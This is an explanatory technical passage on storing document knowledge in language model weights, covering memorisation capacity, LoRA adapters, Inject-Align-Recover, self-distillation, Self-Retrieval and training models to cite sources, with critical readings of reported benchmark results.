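The middle row is a guess based on another guess. It could be too high, since many web pages repeat the same facts, but it could also be much too low. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

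Language models with more than 300 billion parameters exist, so size alone doesn't rule out storing even the wording of the pages. The number of exposures may be the bigger obstacle. At about 4.5 characters per token, the 201 million pages come to 134 billion tokens, so training on each page 1,000 times would take 134 trillion. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion.

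Other training text can also reduce how much a model retains about a particular fact or document. When seven eighths of the tokens in Allen-Zhu and Li's training data were junk, and each useful fact had 100 exposures, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge. Putting a special marker, similar to a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Morris and colleagues found that once a collection of ordinary text exceeds a model's capacity, the model starts replacing details of individual documents with general patterns. These patterns help it predict new text, but questions about a particular document require the details.

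### Why reading a text is not enough

A model may fail to recall a fact that is in its weights when someone asks for it. Suppose a model trains on "Sala Baker played the villain Sauron". It learns to give "Sauron" a high probability after "Sala Baker played the villain". To answer "Who played Sauron?", it must produce "Sala Baker" after "Sauron", and it gets no practice at that order from the training sentence.

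One remedy is to express each fact in many ways. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) explains that language models struggle to extract facts from documents without question-and-answer training unless those facts appeared in their training data in different forms and positions. Large training collections naturally provide this variety for well-known facts, because many pages repeat them. When a fact appears in only one document, developers have to create the variety, usually by having another model write paraphrases and questions.

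DSI-QG's synthetic queries served a similar purpose, but they only trained the model to output a docid. A closed-book model trains on questions paired with their answers, so it lowers its loss by learning the facts themselves.

### Fifteen documents in an adapter

Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, tried this on a small scale, with a version of the language model Gemma 4 whose weights take up four bits each. He left these weights alone and trained an adapter, a set of small additional matrices. In the method he used, called LoRA, a layer's weight matrix W becomes

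$$W' = W + BA$$

up to a constant factor. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the number of new parameters grows in proportion to r, the adapter's rank. The adapter first trained on the documents' text and paraphrases of it, then on questions and answers without the text. A language model had extracted the facts and written ten questions for each, eight for training and two for testing.

The table compares the adapter with the unmodified Gemma model on 15 documents. The scores include some questions about facts that were not in the training data, where the right response was to decline to answer.

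| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Adapter, no text | 85.7% |
| Gemma with five passages from BM25 | 62.6% |
| Gemma with the passage that contains the answer | 67.5% |

Gemma's result when given the right passage makes the comparison suspect, since answering from a passage should be easier than answering from memory. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges that the scoring favours the adapter. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, is contained in it or shares most of its words. The adapter had trained on thousands of short answers in the expected style, while Gemma tends to paraphrase. BM25 ranked the right passage in its top five for 86% of the questions, so a model trained to read passages and answer in the same style might have closed most of the gap.

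The test also measures a narrow kind of recall. The adapter practised each tested fact in eight wordings and was then tested on it in two new ones. The score doesn't show how well the adapter would answer questions about facts the question writer passed over.

The choice of questions made a large difference to the score. An earlier set, with long answers and much trivia, gave a score of only 57.7%. Shortening the answers to between one and six words and dropping the trivia raised it to 85.7%. The training and test questions came from the same facts, so the change probably made the test easier as well as improving the training.

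Accuracy fell as the collection grew. With an adapter of rank 64, recall of known facts dropped from 71.1% on 25 documents to 50.0% on 50. Doubling the rank raised it to 64.0%. On 99 documents, the best adapter had rank 256 and reached 68.4% after further work on the answers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The rank-64 adapter has 103 million parameters, or nearly seven million for each of the 15 documents. The arithmetic above implies that 1,500 parameters should be enough to store the full wording of a 3,000-character page. The documents may well have been longer than that, and an adapter may store facts less efficiently than a model trained from scratch. Even so, a practical method is evidently very far from the theoretical capacity.

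### What else the model forgets

*Inject, Align, Recover* tested larger collections and also measured how much general ability the models lost. Its training method has the three stages in its title:

1. Inject: the model learns to continue a document, to rebuild it from a summary or outline, and to write it out in response to a short instruction.
2. Align: the model trains on questions and answers drawn from the documents.
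3. Recover: the developers merge the trained model with the original.

In the simplest kind of merging, if $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{IA}}$ the weights after the first two stages, the merged weights are

$$\theta_R = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_{\text{IA}} - \theta_0)$$

With λ = 0.5, a weight that training had moved from 0.2 to 0.6 goes back to 0.4.

The table shows results for two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on documents from Common Corpus, a public text collection. "Documents" is the share of held-out questions whose answers a panel of language models judged at least partly correct. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

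| Model and training | Documents | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 34.3 | 84.8 | 65.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 42.4 | 51.1 | 8.8 |
| All three stages | 50.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |
| 32 billion parameters, original | 47.2 | 87.5 | 74.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 56.4 | 58.5 | 44.0 |
| First two stages | 63.9 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| All three stages | 62.8 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

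The smaller model gained 16 points on the documents and lost 46 on MMLU. Its MMLU score of 19.5% is below the 25% that guessing randomly among four options would give, so the model can't simply have forgotten the subjects. It probably often failed to reply with one of the options. The larger model gained about as much on the documents and kept its MMLU score, but it still lost 20 points on IFEval.

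The original models already answered a third to a half of the questions correctly, so much of the final score doesn't come from the new training. Even after all three stages, the larger model got 37% of the questions wrong. The comparison includes no system that retrieves text, so it can't show whether training on the documents works better than looking them up.

Repeating the questions more was sometimes enough to outscore the full method. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on questions and answers for as many tokens as the first two stages use scored 40.4% on the Common Corpus documents, compared with 36.5% for the full method, but its general abilities suffered more.

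### A model that teaches itself

A less damaging method may be to let the model learn from its own answers. In Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, one model plays two roles. The teacher has the document in its prompt, and the student does not. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. For a question x, a document C and an answer y, the loss is

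$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities of the teacher and the student.

Either the teacher or the student has to write the practice answer y. The teacher may write sentences the student might never have begun by itself, but when the student writes, the answer soon turns generic and leaves the teacher little to correct. Talaei and colleagues let the student write but switch to the teacher at any token where the two models' probabilities differ by more than a set amount. For a question about a company's marketing team, both models begin with "Marketing team is". The teacher then takes over and starts to describe the team's leadership, which the document covers.

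In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, all versions of the method improved the model's answers to chemistry questions. They differed in how much they harmed its average score on six general tests:

| Who writes the practice answers | Chemistry questions | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 34.2 | |
| Teacher | 65.0 | −6.6 |
| Student | 71.0 | −4.5 |
| Student, with the teacher stepping in | 73.5 | −1.4 |

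This test measured a skill rather than memory for documents. In separate tests on a fictional company's memo and Wikipedia articles about recent disasters, the mixed method came within 1.4 points of the version in which the student writes everything, while using 38% to 48% fewer training tokens. How much a model forgets when trained on documents therefore depends partly on the training method, but the evidence doesn't yet include a large collection.

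### Self-Retrieval: writing the passage itself

A model that had memorised its documents could answer a query by writing out the relevant passage. *Self-Retrieval* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that works this way. The model is given single sentences and learns to write the whole passage each one comes from. It also trains on questions paired with the right title and passage, and learns to judge whether a passage can answer a question.

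For a new question, the model generates five titles and up to ten passages for each title. A prefix tree of the collection restricts the output to text that appears in the collection. The model then evaluates each passage. A passage's final score is its title's score multiplied by a second score, which falls as the model becomes more likely to reject the passage.

On about a million Wikipedia passages, the version based on Llama 2 put a correct passage first for 63.4% of the Google questions, compared with 57.6% for the best dense system, which included a separate reranking model. The scores on TriviaQA were closer, at 59.9% and 58.6%. The dense system did better on the Google questions when the first five results were counted, with 81.4% compared with 79.3%.

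The model stops writing as soon as its words match only one passage, and the system then adds the rest of the text, although Tang and colleagues describe the collection as internalised in the weights. In the three-document collection, only the film document begins with "Sala", so once the model has written that word, the system can supply the rest, including the name Sauron.

The opening words of a passage therefore serve as its identifier, and the full text still comes from a store. The model was trained to generate complete passages, so its weights may hold much more than the openings. By the arithmetic above, a million passages of up to 200 words would fit, since they total about 1.2 billion characters and a model with 6.7 billion parameters could hold about 13 billion bits. But training used one example per sentence and three passes through the data, so each passage came up perhaps 30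 times, far short of 1,000. Removing the prefix tree and comparing the passages the model generates with the originals could show what it has memorised.

Self-Retrieval can also write an answer after the passage. By then the passage is in its context, so this is open-book answering.

### Learning facts with their source

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to answer questions without any text to consult and then cite the document it had learned the fact from. They built 100,000 short documents, each of which mixes facts about two to four invented people. Every fact occurs in exactly one document. Each document's identifier combines the first three letters of the people's last names, in random order. For "Where does Lora Johnston work?", the right output is "Microsoft Teams", followed by the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

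The model, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, was first trained on all the documents with their identifiers inserted. It was then trained to answer and cite on questions about half of the documents. The test used questions about the other half, so the model had to connect facts and identifiers that had appeared together only in the documents.

Citation quality depended heavily on where the identifier appeared in the training text. When it appeared once, at the end of the document, the model answered well but cited badly. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had learned to connect the identifier with the document as a whole rather than with individual facts. DSI's indexing examples work in much the same way. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, though it made the training text about 80% longer. Leaving the identifier at the end also worked if the model learned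 to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier.

With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. It cited the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right for about 42% of all questions. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it answered 95.9% of the questions correctly but cited the right document for only 39.8% of those.

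Training also had to include each document with its sentences in several different orders. Copying the facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

Since the identifiers contain parts of last names, the model could have guessed them from the name in the question. Khalifa and colleagues checked this by comparing questions about different people with the same last name. If the model were relying on the name, it should suggest similar documents for both people. The overlap between its top ten suggestions for each person averaged only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to one or two documents in common.

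### Cite Pretrain: real documents and their titles

Real documents are less regular than a list of facts. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested citation on 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, the wider web, scientific papers and invented documents that no model could have seen before. The model cites documents by title, and constrained decoding limits it to titles that exist.

They call the simple approach passive indexing. The model reads a piece of a document followed by its title. Their own method, active indexing, adds questions and answers written by other models, which practise the connection in both directions:

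- From the title to the facts: the question names a document and asks about something in it.
- From the facts to the title: the question needs facts from several related documents, and the answer cites the title for each one.

This expanded the training text to about seven times its original length. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The citation score is the share of citations that support the statement. For papers and invented documents, it is the share that name the expected document.

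| Training on the documents | Wikipedia, answers | Citations | Papers, answers | Citations | Invented, answers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 20.0 | 65.9 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 0.9 |
| Title after each piece | 21.5 | 24.1 | 65.7 | 2.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 22.5 | 20.5 | 62.4 | 2.5 | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| Active indexing | 27.6 | 30.9 | 66.6 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 24.4 |

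Repeating the identifier after each fact, which had worked on Khalifa and colleagues' synthetic documents, hardly helped here. Active indexing helped a lot, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong or unsupported. The Wikipedia citations were fairly good even without training on the documents, because many Wikipedia titles are the names of their subjects.

Another test on the invented documents shows where passive indexing fails. The figures show how often the model's first choice was the right title.

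| What the model sees | Passive | Passive, more repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| Part of the document | 5.8 | 10.6 | 72.8 |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6 | 6.6 | 66.4 |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 |

More repetition taught the model which title belongs to which document but not how to use that knowledge when given a question. DSI had the same weakness, and generated questions were the most effective fix there too.

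Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model simply picks the title that sounds most like the answer. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer. When the right title was among the most similar, 55.9% of citations were correct. In the hardest group, where the right title ranked 761st on average, 40.0% were correct. The model must therefore have learned many connections that aren't apparent from the titles.

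When retrieval was poor, the model's own citations were better than those of a system that retrieves five documents, but they were worse when retrieval was good. Combining the two generally worked best. Huang and colleagues see the model's citations as both a safeguard for retrieval and an alternative to it.

### Does a correct citation show where the answer came from?

A citation can be correct, in that the document supports the answer, even if the model learned the answer somewhere else. The results for scientific papers suggest that this is common. Training on the papers raised the model's citation score from 0.6 to 32.6 but its answer score only from 65.9 to 66.6, so most of the new citations probably belong to answers that the model could already give.

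In both systems, the model also writes the answer before the identifier, so it can choose a source to fit a finished answer. When Huang and colleagues supplied the correct answers, the model named the right title for 66.4% of them, which shows that it can find sources for answers it did not write. To produce such a citation, the model searches its memory for a supporting document, much like generative retrieval with the answer added to the query.

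In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, each fact appears in only one document and the people described are fictional, so apart from lucky guesses, the model must have learned each correct answer from that document. Yet it cited the wrong document for more than half of its correct answers. The ability to recall a fact is evidently at least partly separate from the ability to cite its source.

A direct test would be to change the document and check whether the answer changes. Developers could train two copies of a model, one on the original collection and one on a version in which document 41 and all the questions generated from it name a different actor as Sauron. If the second model still answers "Sala Baker" and cites document 41, the answer came from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining. The check for similar titles can't reveal this, because it varies only how easy the title is to guess.

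Readers who want to verify an answer may not care where the model learned it, as long as the cited document supports it. They have to open the document to check, so even a model that holds the whole collection in its weights needs a separate copy of the text. RICHES quotes its evidence directly from such a copy, but that evidence also often failed to support the answer.

### Changing what the model has learned

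When a document is corrected, a closed-book model is harder to update than a generative retriever, which can keep the same docid. The closed-book model has learned the old fact from the document, its paraphrases and dozens of generated questions. Developers have to regenerate the paraphrases and questions, then train the new fact over the old one. Talaei and colleagues tested recent events that were new to the model, not corrections of facts it had already learned.

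Developers can easily remove a whole collection by deleting its adapter and keeping the original model. Removing a single document requires changing or retraining the adapter. Taking the document's title off the list of valid titles would prevent the model from citing the document but not from repeating its contents. The model would then attribute the document's facts to another document, because it could only write one of the remaining titles.
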